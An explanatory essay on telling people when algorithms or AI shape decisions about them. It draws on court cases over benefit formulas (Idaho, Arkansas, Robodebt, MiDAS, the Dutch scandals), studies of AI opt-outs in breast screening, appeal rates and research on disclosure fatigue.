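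The agency has an interest in saving money and treating similar people alike. It can argue that an algorithm is more consistent than a group of nurses, and it may well be right. But printing both years' answers would cost little, because the software already holds them. Suppose care costs $25 an hour, so that 12 hours a week cost $15,600 a year. If fuller letters led the agency to correct one wrongful cut of that size for every hundred letters sent, they would preserve an average of $156 worth of care a year per letter. Judges don't make this calculation, and an agency might count the restored care as an expense, but it has no legitimate interest in withholding care that it owes.

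So Denise has a good claim to an explanation. She has no separate constitutional right to be told that an algorithm was used, but the agency could hardly explain her band truthfully without describing how it derived the band from her answers.

### Idaho's secret formula

Adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho have tested these arguments for almost 15 years. Each gets an annual budget for care at home. An assessor visits, fills in a form of about six pages and types the answers into a computer. According to the Idaho federal district court's decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted dollars for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. The state had used statistics to choose the amounts, but the software only added and subtracted them.

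In July 2011, Idaho lowered the starting sum from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, changed the weights and stopped counting the need for help with mobility. Many budgets fell that autumn. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2015 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quotes the letters sent to recipients. They mentioned an assessment and a file review, followed by "your individual budget is calculated to be" and an amount. A recipient couldn't tell whether the assessor had changed an answer or the state had changed the formula. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the claimants, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state refused to reveal the formula and called its reasons "trade secrets".

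Twelve people sued in January 2012. The state then proposed a letter with the whole calculation and the completed form attached, but the district court rejected it because it still didn't explain why the budget had changed. Denise could use this year's calculation to check the arithmetic, but she would also need last year's to see what the agency had done differently.

Idaho also argued that nobody had a right to the same budget the next year, because the state recalculated everyone's budget annually. The Ninth Circuit answered that a state can't limit a property right by citing its own procedure for reducing it. The state must give reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense".

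The lawsuit also exposed problems that no letter would have revealed. Idaho began with 3,512 records, discarded many that had obvious errors or missing data, and built its formula from 733. One record showed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the formula would give up to 10% or 15% of people too little, but they never checked the actual number. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reexamined.

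In 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that the formula's unreliability alone violated due process. It ordered the state to plan how to improve and test the formula, and how to define the vague "health and safety" standard for raising a budget. The state also had to let people use their assessment booklets on appeal, despite the publisher's copyright. A service coordinator had testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice, and the court required the state to find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut.

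The parties settled, and Idaho chose a new assessment from another publisher, which refused to let claimants see the manual that assessors follow. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2023), a magistrate judge found that without the manual the assessment would remain "a black box", and refused to let the state withhold it unconditionally. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, which had to restart its search. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the judge held the state in contempt when it was almost three years past its deadline for a new system. Idaho was still choosing an assessment in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

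The claimants have done better than this suggests. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* tells them that their budgets will stay at the highest level since July 2011 until the new system is ready, and that Medicaid will pay a trained helper for their appeals. But Idaho could have saved itself years by asking the publisher, before choosing the assessment, whether claimants would be allowed to read the manual.

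### Arkansas replaces its nurses

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how much home care a disabled person needed. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by fixed rules. Almost half of the programme's beneficiaries lost services, according to *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a ruling by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arkansas. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, was one of them. Patient Safety Learning's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that the state halved her hours of care although her needs hadn't changed.

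The problem came to light because people phoned Legal Aid of Arkansas "en masse", its lawyer Kevin De Liban recalls in a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He describes clients with bedsores and clients lying in their own waste. The lawsuits that followed revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in 2018. Dobbs couldn't have discovered this from a letter that gave only her new hours, but she might have suspected it if the state had listed the conditions it counted.

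The courts dealt with two failures to inform people. In November 2016 a federal judge ordered Arkansas to write to each person in plain terms, refer to the method when explaining the cut, and be as specific as practicable about the person's health conditions. A state judge found that the agency hadn't properly announced the method before adopting it. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, which the claimants said averaged 43% of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

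A public announcement lets people object to a rule before it affects anyone, but the agency doesn't have to act on their objections. After a later order barred the algorithm, the agency adopted an emergency rule to keep using it. The state's highest court found that this complied with the order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

Arkansas introduced a different assessment in 2019. Medicaid rules require at least ten days' notice of a cut, and a person who appeals in time keeps their services until the hearing. Three people in the *Elder* case asked to keep theirs and lost them anyway, two of them for about three months. The agency called this a mistake, which even a perfect letter wouldn't have prevented.

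### Notices in court in 2025 and 2026

Florida lost a similar case over much simpler calculations. The state had ended people's Medicaid after finding their income too high. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held in *Chianne D. v. Harris* (2026) that the state's notices violated due process. The court wrote that the notices "border on the incomprehensible", according to the *Case Explainer* from the National Health Law Program, one of the groups that brought the case. The judge stopped these terminations until families receive clear notices that include the household size and income the state used, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid*. A federal appeals court upheld the decision on November 4, 2026, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v.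 Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*.

Comparing an income with a limit doesn't require AI. But a mother who doesn't know the state counted three people in her household instead of four is in the same position as Tom, who doesn't know his lender counted four loans instead of three.

Gillian Filyaw of Nebraska had less success with her claim that the state ended her Medicaid without proper notice. The Eighth Circuit threw out her case in 2025 because of sovereign immunity, which largely protects states from being sued without their consent. Federal courts can order state officials to stop an ongoing violation, but the courts found none here. In January 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Filyaw v. Corsi*.

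The same appeals court had let the Arkansas claimants continue their case because the state would reassess them every year with the same system. Denise still gets care and faces another assessment, so her case looks more like theirs. If the agency had ended her care altogether, her complaint about the letter might have been just as good, but federal courts might have refused to hear it.

### When the computer says you owe money

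Other governments have used software to accuse people of taking too much in benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total, so the government divided it by 26.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and then correctly reports no earnings for 13 fortnights on benefits. His A$26,000 income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming.

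The government asked people to confirm or correct their income online, without making clear what would happen if they didn't. Those who couldn't produce payslips, sometimes from years before, could receive a bill based on their average income. Complaints were public by early 2017. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts calculated this way, but their decisions weren't public, and the government kept using the method. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that averages alone couldn't establish a debt.

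By then the Australian government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, recommended in 2023 that agencies tell people in plain language about automated decisions and publish the rules behind them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Michigan had made much the same mistake with MiDAS, an unemployment benefits system it launched in 2013. The system could spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks and treat the resulting mismatch as possible fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and it could find people guilty of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund.

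A state review later found that about 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings made by computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an employee played some part. Human involvement helped, but not nearly enough. A 2017 court settlement barred fraud findings by computer alone, and in 2022 Michigan's highest court allowed victims to seek damages. Lawyers still find errors in the state's benefits software. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes a disabled woman who was refused Medicaid because of what her attorney called an IT error.

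The Netherlands had two scandals in which people didn't know that software had singled them out. One involved SyRI, which combined data from many agencies to flag people for fraud investigations. The government didn't routinely tell the people it flagged, and it kept the risk indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. Civil society groups challenged the law itself, so nobody had to prove a mistake in their own case. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life, partly because it was too opaque for anyone to check. The judges couldn't verify the government's claim that the model was simple.

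In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded a whole year's allowance back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 a machine-learning model helped choose which applications to check, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Parents didn't know about the score, often couldn't find out what they had done wrong, and received files with pages blacked out. A lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists pieced together what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, the government resigned a month later, and recognised victims became entitled to at least €30,000.

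### What a better letter could have done

Most of these systems used fixed rules or ordinary arithmetic, but that makes little difference to the person who gets the letter. Even though Robodebt's method can be explained in one sentence, people couldn't challenge it until they knew it had divided their annual income by 26. Governments had less excuse for hiding a simple formula than they would have for failing to explain a complicated model.

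| System | What a good explanation could have revealed | What it could not have fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho budgets | The formula had changed | The formula came from poor data |
| Arkansas home care | Which health conditions the software counted | The agency stopped care during appeals |
| MiDAS | Which wages it assigned to which weeks | Silence counted as fraud |
| SyRI | A person had been flagged, and why | The law allowed too much secret data-matching |
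| Dutch childcare benefits | Which document was missing | Small errors led to full repayment |
| Robodebt | The debt came from an average | The calculation was unlawful, and people had to disprove it |

Much of the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme came from requiring claimants to disprove their debts. A claimant who understood exactly how the scheme had calculated his debt still had to find payslips from an employer that might no longer exist. Explaining the method to everyone could have led more people to question its legality, and sooner. But the government continued even after tribunal members understood the method and rejected it, so someone had to order it to stop.

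### Public registers of algorithms

Governments could expose such methods earlier by publishing a list of the algorithms they use. The Dutch government opened a public register in December 2022 that describes each listed algorithm's purpose, its data and the part humans play. But in 2024, 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems to the Netherlands Court of Audit, and only about 5% of those systems were in the register.

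Britain has a common format for such entries, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. In March 2025 a parliamentary committee complained that these departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records by that January. Neither register can reliably show that an agency doesn't use an algorithm.

The EU is building a database of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. In *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, Naranjo and Day (2026), writing for a civil liberties group, report that the May deal to amend the Act reduced what suppliers must disclose in the database. The deal largely kept the duty to register systems that look high-risk but that a company has decided are not, which should help outsiders question those decisions.

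Denise would learn little about her own case even from a complete register. She could read that her agency uses an algorithm to assess home care, and perhaps what its questions cover, but not that it put her in a lower band because of an answer about getting out of bed. She would also have to suspect that an algorithm was involved before she thought to look. Registers are more useful to lawyers, journalists and researchers, who can ask for the tests behind a system or notice that several clients have the same problem. An agency could make its entry useful to Denise too by linking to it in her letter, next to the answers that changed her band.

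## Does telling people change what happens to them?

Telling people that AI contributed to a decision seems to change the outcome for very few of them, though hardly anyone has tested this directly. It could change the outcome in four ways. Maria could choose differently, for instance by asking for a radiologist to read her scan without AI. She could become more or less willing to follow her doctor's advice. Denise could contest the cut to her care. Or the agency could take more care because it knows it will have to tell people what it did, which would help even claimants who never read its letters.

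The evidence on choice is fairly good because screening programmes have counted how many women refuse AI. Trials have measured whether patients act on an AI diagnosis, but they also changed how quickly patients got the result. Many statistics on appeals exist, but none isolates the effect of mentioning AI. Most evidence on how organisations behave comes from other kinds of disclosure.

### Hardly any women opt out of AI in breast screening

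Four Swedish screening sites told women about a trial of AI in invitation letters and text messages, and let them opt out when they came for their mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report that only 127 of the 80,160 women who came opted out, about 0.2%. In Aberdeen, Scotland, the letter came with an information sheet, answers to common questions and instructions for opting out. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, counted 43 opt-outs in a London project that recorded 10,878 screenings, but the AI in that project ran only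 in the background and couldn't affect anyone's care.

Surveys suggest that many more women would opt out. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a study of women's preferences, 12% refused screening in all eight of the AI programmes they considered, more than twenty times the share who opted out in Aberdeen. Refusing also meant giving up more in the survey, if only hypothetically, because the only alternative was no screening. The women in Sweden and Aberdeen could refuse the AI and still have people read their mammograms.

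Some women presumably never read the letter, and others may have meant to object and not bothered. People can also accept AI they dislike because it's convenient. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 298 Danish patients after software had checked their eyes at their usual clinic. Staff had told them that only the software would assess the images. Although 44% agreed that an eye doctor's experience would catch more, 58% would accept screening at the clinic again, and only 20% said the same of screening by an eye doctor.

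A more serious weakness is that the opt-out rates include only women who turned up. A woman who stayed at home because the letter put her off isn't one of the 127. To measure this effect, a programme would have to send some women a letter that mentions AI and others a letter that doesn't, then compare attendance. No screening programme seems to have published such a comparison.

EDITH, a British trial, won't settle this either. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), it plans to include 660,000 women and will record how many opt out and why. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) promises two human readers to anyone who opts out in time, and warns that the AI's involvement can't be undone if it has already looked at the images. But women get this information whether or not AI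 helps read their own mammograms, so the trial can't show whether the information keeps anyone away.

Opt-out rates also depend on what happens to people who do nothing. Ten US mammography practices offered AI only to women who paid extra for it, and 36% enrolled, according to RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a press release from a radiologists' society. When women have to ask to avoid AI, more than 99% get it, so neither figure is a good measure of how many want it.

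The US programme is still the clearest case of disclosure changing someone's care, since a woman had to hear about the AI before she could buy it. Practices found 43% more cancers per woman screened among those who enrolled. The researchers, who work for the AI company DeepHealth, attributed 21 percentage points of that increase to the programme and the other 22 to higher-risk women being more likely to enrol.

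### What an opt-out costs

In an invented screening programme, two human readers find 50 cancers per 10,000 women and AI-supported reading finds 60. A difference of 10 is realistic, since Lång and colleagues report 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and in Aberdeen the AI led to 11 additional diagnoses among 10,889 women. Suppose 5% of women opt out of AI-supported reading, about ten times the rate in Aberdeen. Those 500 women still have two human readers, so the expected loss is 5% of the ten extra cancers, or half a cancer detected per 10,000 women.

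| Change to the example | Expected loss per 10,000 women |
|---|---|
| None: 5% opt out and have two human readers | 0.5 cancers |
| Only 0.5% opt out | 0.05 |
| AI-supported reading finds 2 extra cancers instead of 10 | 0.1 |
| The women who opt out have twice the average risk | 1 |
| 5% stay away from screening altogether | 3 |

Women who stay away matter most because they lose the benefit of all 60 detections, not just the extra ten. Nobody has measured how many women do so. A clumsy letter that frightened 1% of women away would prevent more detections than a clear one that led 5% to ask for human readers.

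The estimate of half a cancer probably overstates the harm of opting out. The Swedish difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and part of it came from in situ cancers (60 with AI, 38 without), some of which might never have caused harm. A better measure is how many cancers turn up between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Screening with AI did catch a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it.

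If women opted out of AI, screening staff would notice the extra work before the missed cancers. In the Swedish trial, each mammogram took about 1.16 readings on average with AI and 2.08 without. If 500 women opted out, radiologists would have to do about 460 more readings, which is a nuisance but not a good reason to keep the AI secret.

### Customers and job applicants

Disclosure can have large effects outside medicine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues ran a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as the company's proficient employees, but purchases fell by about 80% when the bot said at the start that it was a machine. Customers were then curter with the bot and thought it knew less.

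That is probably the strongest evidence that a single sentence about AI can change behaviour, but it's a poor guide to Maria's case. A customer loses nothing by hanging up on a sales call and may well be better off.

Job applicants don't seem to mind as much. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel report an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. When applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a human recruiter, 78% chose the AI. About 5% of those who got the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it. AI interviews also led to 12% more job offers, but that was an effect of the interviews, not of telling applicants that the interviewer was an AI.

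Another recruitment experiment, *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2023), did vary what people were told. The gap between men's and women's completion rates for a technology job application was smaller when applicants expected AI to assess them. Survey results suggest that women expected less bias from AI than from a human. So disclosure can attract people as well as put them off, depending on what they think of the human alternative.

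### Do patients act on an AI diagnosis?

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything. Software can now detect the damage within minutes at an ordinary clinic, but detection only helps if the patient then sees an eye specialist. Trials of this software therefore measure what patients do, not just what they say they would do.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) studied 164 Americans aged 8 to 21. Half had an eye exam on the spot, with software making the diagnosis and no doctor checking it. The other half got a referral to an eye specialist and some teaching about why the exam mattered. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 22% of the others. The software found signs of disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) then saw a specialist.

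The trial compares that 64% with the same 22%, which is misleading because the 22% went for a routine check and none of them turned out to have the disease. Someone who has just heard that their eyes may be damaged has a much better reason to go. Still, most of this small group acted on a diagnosis they knew came from a machine.

A trial in Rwanda made a fairer comparison. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI in diabetic eye disease, AI software identified 275 patients who needed to see a specialist. Of those who heard its result immediately, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a human to grade their images.

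The AI group also got its answer several days sooner, while the patients were still at the clinic and thinking about their eyes, so we can't conclude that patients obey AI more readily than people. If the quick answer raised attendance by 17 percentage points and hearing that it came from AI lowered it by 5, the trial would have found the same 12-point difference.

Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, combined six studies and found that the odds of attending follow-up were 1.89 times as high with AI. They think instant results are the most likely reason. Their exact figure is hard to trust, because they report higher odds ratios for both adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), and an average of the two groups can't be lower than both. A trial described in *Artificial intelligence-supported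 diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* won't isolate the effect of disclosure either, because patients in its AI group get counselling along with their immediate result.

Researchers could isolate the effect of telling people by giving everyone a result from the same software at the same moment and varying only how clearly the nurse says that it came from software. No such study seems to exist for any AI diagnosis. The nearest evidence comes from vignettes like those of Schaffernak and colleagues, in which a doctor's use of AI affected trust more than willingness to follow advice.

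Aberdeen's screening service came closest to telling women what Maria would want to know. When the AI flagged a mammogram that human readers had passed, senior readers looked again, and recalled 55 women out of 1,345. At the appointment, a clinician told each woman that the AI had found an area that needed a closer look. Eleven had cancer, and at least those eleven must have gone ahead with a biopsy or surgery, because de Vries and colleagues counted only cancers confirmed from tissue. The study didn't examine whether any of the others hesitated, or whether they would have reacted differently if a radiologist had found the area.

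### Few people appeal, but many who do win

Whether appeals correct many mistakes depends mostly on how many people try.

The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans get their public health insurance. These plans often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research group, found that in 2023 the plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million of these requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Appeals therefore changed between 9% and 10% of all refusals.

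People appeal much less often in other parts of the system. Patients with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials patients appealed. British claimants who take a refusal of the main disability benefit to a tribunal hearing also win often, about two thirds of the time, much like the people in Idaho whose care budgets reviewers reexamined. Lenders don't publish comparable figures, so nobody can say how often people like Tom get a refusal reversed.

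A high reversal rate doesn't mean that most refusals are wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and appeals often include documents that the insurer hadn't seen. The US health department's inspector general checked more directly by having experts review a sample of Medicare Advantage plans' refusals from 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is much lower than the 82% reversal rate, but it would still be hundreds of thousands of people a year if the rate has stayed about the same.

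### Algorithms and nursing home care

The best-known dispute over AI in these plans concerns nH Predict, an algorithm used by a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. It compares a patient with earlier patients to predict how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides staff and doesn't make coverage decisions.

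The family of Gene Lokken and other patients sued that November. Lokken was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the lawsuit, the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after less than three weeks, although his therapists thought he needed more. The family appealed, lost, and paid for his care themselves until he died. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the case continue on the argument that the insurer had broken its contract, which promised that doctors and clinical staff would make these decisions.

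The lawsuit alleges that more than 90% of the denials are reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Its lawyers present the 90% as the algorithm's error rate, which doesn't follow, because the few patients who appeal may not be typical. Stronger evidence comes from a Senate committee, which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of this kind of care rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. That doesn't prove the algorithm caused the rise, but patients couldn't have noticed it, because each saw only their own letter.

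Patients in these plans already get written notice when their coverage is about to end, with instructions for a fast appeal, but the notice generally doesn't mention a prediction. If the Lokkens had known that software had predicted how many days Mr. Lokken would need to recover, they could have argued that he was older or frailer than the patients it had compared him with. That would have made a stronger appeal, but it might not have persuaded the insurer. Nobody seems to have tested whether mentioning an algorithm makes people more likely to appeal, or to win, in insurance, lending or benefits.

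Some evidence suggests that the wording of a letter affects whether people act on it. Working with the US tax authority, Bhargava and Manoli (2015, *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*) found that more people claimed a tax credit they were owed after receiving a simpler letter that showed how much it was worth. The effect on appeals could well be smaller, because an appeal takes more effort than a claim form.

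### More appeals or fewer mistakes?

In this second invented example, an agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 1% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 80% of them win, the agency corrects 8 mistakes. If a much better letter tripled the number of appeals, the agency would correct 24 mistakes and leave 976. If it instead improved its system enough to cut the share of wrong refusals from 10% to 9%, it would prevent 100 mistakes without anyone having to appeal them.

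The result depends heavily on the 1%:

| Wrongly refused people who appeal | Mistakes corrected | Corrected if appeals triple | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 5% | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 11.7%, as in Medicare Advantage | 94 | 281 | 187 |

If more than 6.25% already appeal, tripling appeals corrects more mistakes than lowering the error rate prevents. So better letters could help a lot in Medicare Advantage and do very little where hardly anyone appeals. Tripling is a generous guess, though. The example also leaves out the effort each change takes. One agency might cut its error rate to 9% by fixing an obvious bug, while another might spend years trying.

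It also treats each mistake as separate. If the software mishandles a particular illness, as it did in Arkansas, a single well-informed appeal could lead the agency to correct hundreds of cases. This is perhaps the best argument for giving explanations even where few people appeal. But someone at the agency has to check other files for the same fault, and that can't be assumed. Australia's government kept issuing Robodebt bills after tribunals had rejected its method.

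### Do organisations behave better when they have to tell people?

Disclosure could help everyone at once if organisations improved their systems to avoid embarrassment. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) suggests that this can happen. It studied tap water in Massachusetts, where larger suppliers had to start mailing customers a yearly report on water quality, including any rule violations. Those suppliers' violations fell by 30% to 44%, and the more serious ones fell by slightly more. Customers can't usually switch to another water company, so the suppliers were probably worried about complaints and bad publicity.

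Public reports can also backfire. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons, hospitals began to avoid very ill patients, and the sickest patients did worse, according to Dranove, Kessler and colleagues in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). A lender that had to publish its model's error rate might similarly avoid applicants whose cases are hard to judge.

All these reports told people how well somebody had performed. A notice that says "we use AI" gives an organisation no reason to improve its system, because the notice is equally true whether the system is excellent or terrible. Companies might become more careful if the notice had to include the error rate or the share of decisions reversed on appeal. Having to explain individual decisions could also make them somewhat more careful, because a lender has to work out why its model made a decision before it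 can explain it, and may notice a silly reason.

Organisations may also avoid disclosing anything. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and tell applicants about the tools. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the others may not have used such tools. Outsiders can't tell which employers are breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge that for themselves.

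No study seems to have compared an organisation's error rate before and after it had to tell people about AI. The screening trials offer a small hint that having to answer to patients affects design. In Aberdeen, the preferences of women attending screening helped shape the study, which kept the final decision with humans. The EDITH team consulted patient representatives about how many extra recalls would be acceptable, and settled on two per 1,000 women. But in both cases researchers asked for women's views while the plan could still change, which goes further than notifying them.

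### Telling people even if nothing changes

One reply is that people can be owed the truth whether or not it improves their results. A doctor should tell a patient that she has an incurable disease even if no treatment would help, because she may want to put her affairs in order or understand what is happening to her. Likewise, Denise may lose her appeal and still have good reason to want to know that her 28 hours came from a questionnaire and not from an official who had thought about her life. If she still believes that someone weighed her needs, the agency has left her with a false picture of how it treated her.

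This is convincing up to a point. The Swedish letters had a purpose even though only 127 of 80,160 women opted out, because the others could also have refused. But the argument supports some kinds of disclosure better than others. The patient with an incurable disease learns something important about herself, while Denise learns almost nothing about her own case from a line about AI in a privacy policy. If a notice did frighten women away from screening, a health service would have to weigh their right to know against the cancers it would miss, or find a less frightening way to tell them.

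## When do notices stop informing people?

People can receive a true and lawful notice and learn nothing from it, most often because they don't read it. This could easily happen with AI notices. Most adults in Pew's survey want to be told about AI even when it only schedules appointments. A hospital that followed this preference would send Maria separate notices about her booking, her scan and her doctor's notes, and she might well pay no more attention to the one about her scan than to the others.

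Disclosure fatigue is the decline in attention to notices as they become more frequent, longer or less useful. The term covers several problems. People respond less to a notice each time they see it (habituation), or the notice contains more than they can take in (overload). Sometimes they have no choice to make, so they gain nothing by reading it. And when nearly every decision comes with the same notice, it no longer helps people tell one decision from another.

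| Problem | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention falls with each repeat, even if the notice is short, and recovers after a break or a change of appearance |
| Overload | People skip or misunderstand a long notice even the first time they see it |
| No choice to make | People ignore even a short, new notice unless they can act on it |
| Loss of signal | People may read and understand the notice, but it doesn't change what they believe about their own case |

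Only habituation and overload are kinds of tiredness. Someone who skips a notice they can't act on may just be saving time, and a shorter notice wouldn't get them to read it.

### How many people read notices

The clearest measurements of habituation come from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's eye movements and brain activity as they viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a second experiment, phone users heeded permission warnings much less by the end of three weeks, though the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

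Those people saw warnings repeatedly within days. Someone invited for breast screening gets a letter every year or every few years, and Tom may get one loan refusal in a decade, so neither is likely to become habituated to that notice. A patient who checks in for dialysis three times a week is much more like the phone users.

People ignore online terms even when they have never seen them before, so studies of these terms mostly measure something other than the effect of repetition. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites research by Bakos and colleagues in which about 1 in 1,000 people looked at a website's terms before agreeing to them. The median visit lasted 29 seconds, enough time to read fewer than 150 of the 2,000 or more words on a typical page. The software company PC Pitstop once included a promise in a licence agreement to pay $1,000 to anyone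 who wrote in, and the first person did so after four months and 3,000 downloads.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020), 543 students signed up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Almost everyone missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

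Overload probably explains some of this, but so does the lack of choice, since users can't negotiate a social network's terms. The studies can't separate the two causes, or show that people would ignore one sentence about AI in a letter refusing them a loan, which they have a strong reason to read.

Cookie banners offer a choice, but people don't seem to think about it much. According to Euronews (2026), about 54% of Europeans click "accept" and 26% click "deny" without much thought. In field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) found that the banner's position affected how many people responded to it (*(Un)informed Consent*). Visitors were also more willing to accept tracking when they had a simple yes or no than when they had to approve each category of cookie. These design changes would have less effect on people who were acting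 on firm views.

In another field experiment, *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) found that many people dismiss banners without choosing anything. According to *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, their main conclusion is that people would be better off setting their preferences once, at a convenient time, than answering site by site.

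Cookie banners are a slightly unfair test of notices in general. Websites earn money when people accept cookies, and many design their banners to make refusing tiresome. Some of what people call fatigue is a reaction to that design. Bruegel reports that fewer than 15% of the 10,000 most popular European sites have banners that fully comply with the GDPR.

### Patients who read the form and still don't understand it

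Patients often don't understand medical consent forms, even with help. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that patients commonly answer only a third to a half of simple questions correctly, even right after more teaching than any clinic could provide. In one study, researchers mailed people an explanation of how a health plan's payments might influence its doctors, then phoned to quiz them and repeat what they had missed. People's knowledge improved greatly, but most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

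Volunteers in clinical trials do somewhat better. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies. About three quarters of participants understood they could leave the trial at any time, but only about half understood that chance would determine their treatment.

So people can grasp a simple fact that affects what they may do, but have much more trouble with an unfamiliar concept. That is mildly encouraging for a notice that AI marked a spot on a scan, but less so for the long list of facts that heart patients wanted in Stroud and colleagues' focus groups, such as details of training data and validation. None of these studies shows that people tire of repeated notices, though, and a patient who is frightened or in pain may take in very little of a form even the first time she sees it.

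### Warnings on almost everything

California's Proposition 65 is the standard example of a warning that no longer informs people. Companies must warn people if a product could expose them to harmful amounts of any of about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or reproductive harm. The Los Angeles Times (2020) found it nearly impossible for shoppers to use the warnings, because products with or without one may carry a high risk, a low risk or no risk. Companies have reason to warn unnecessarily, since leaving out a warning can lead to a lawsuit, which is a much greater risk to them. In 2018, companies paid $35 million in 829 settlements.

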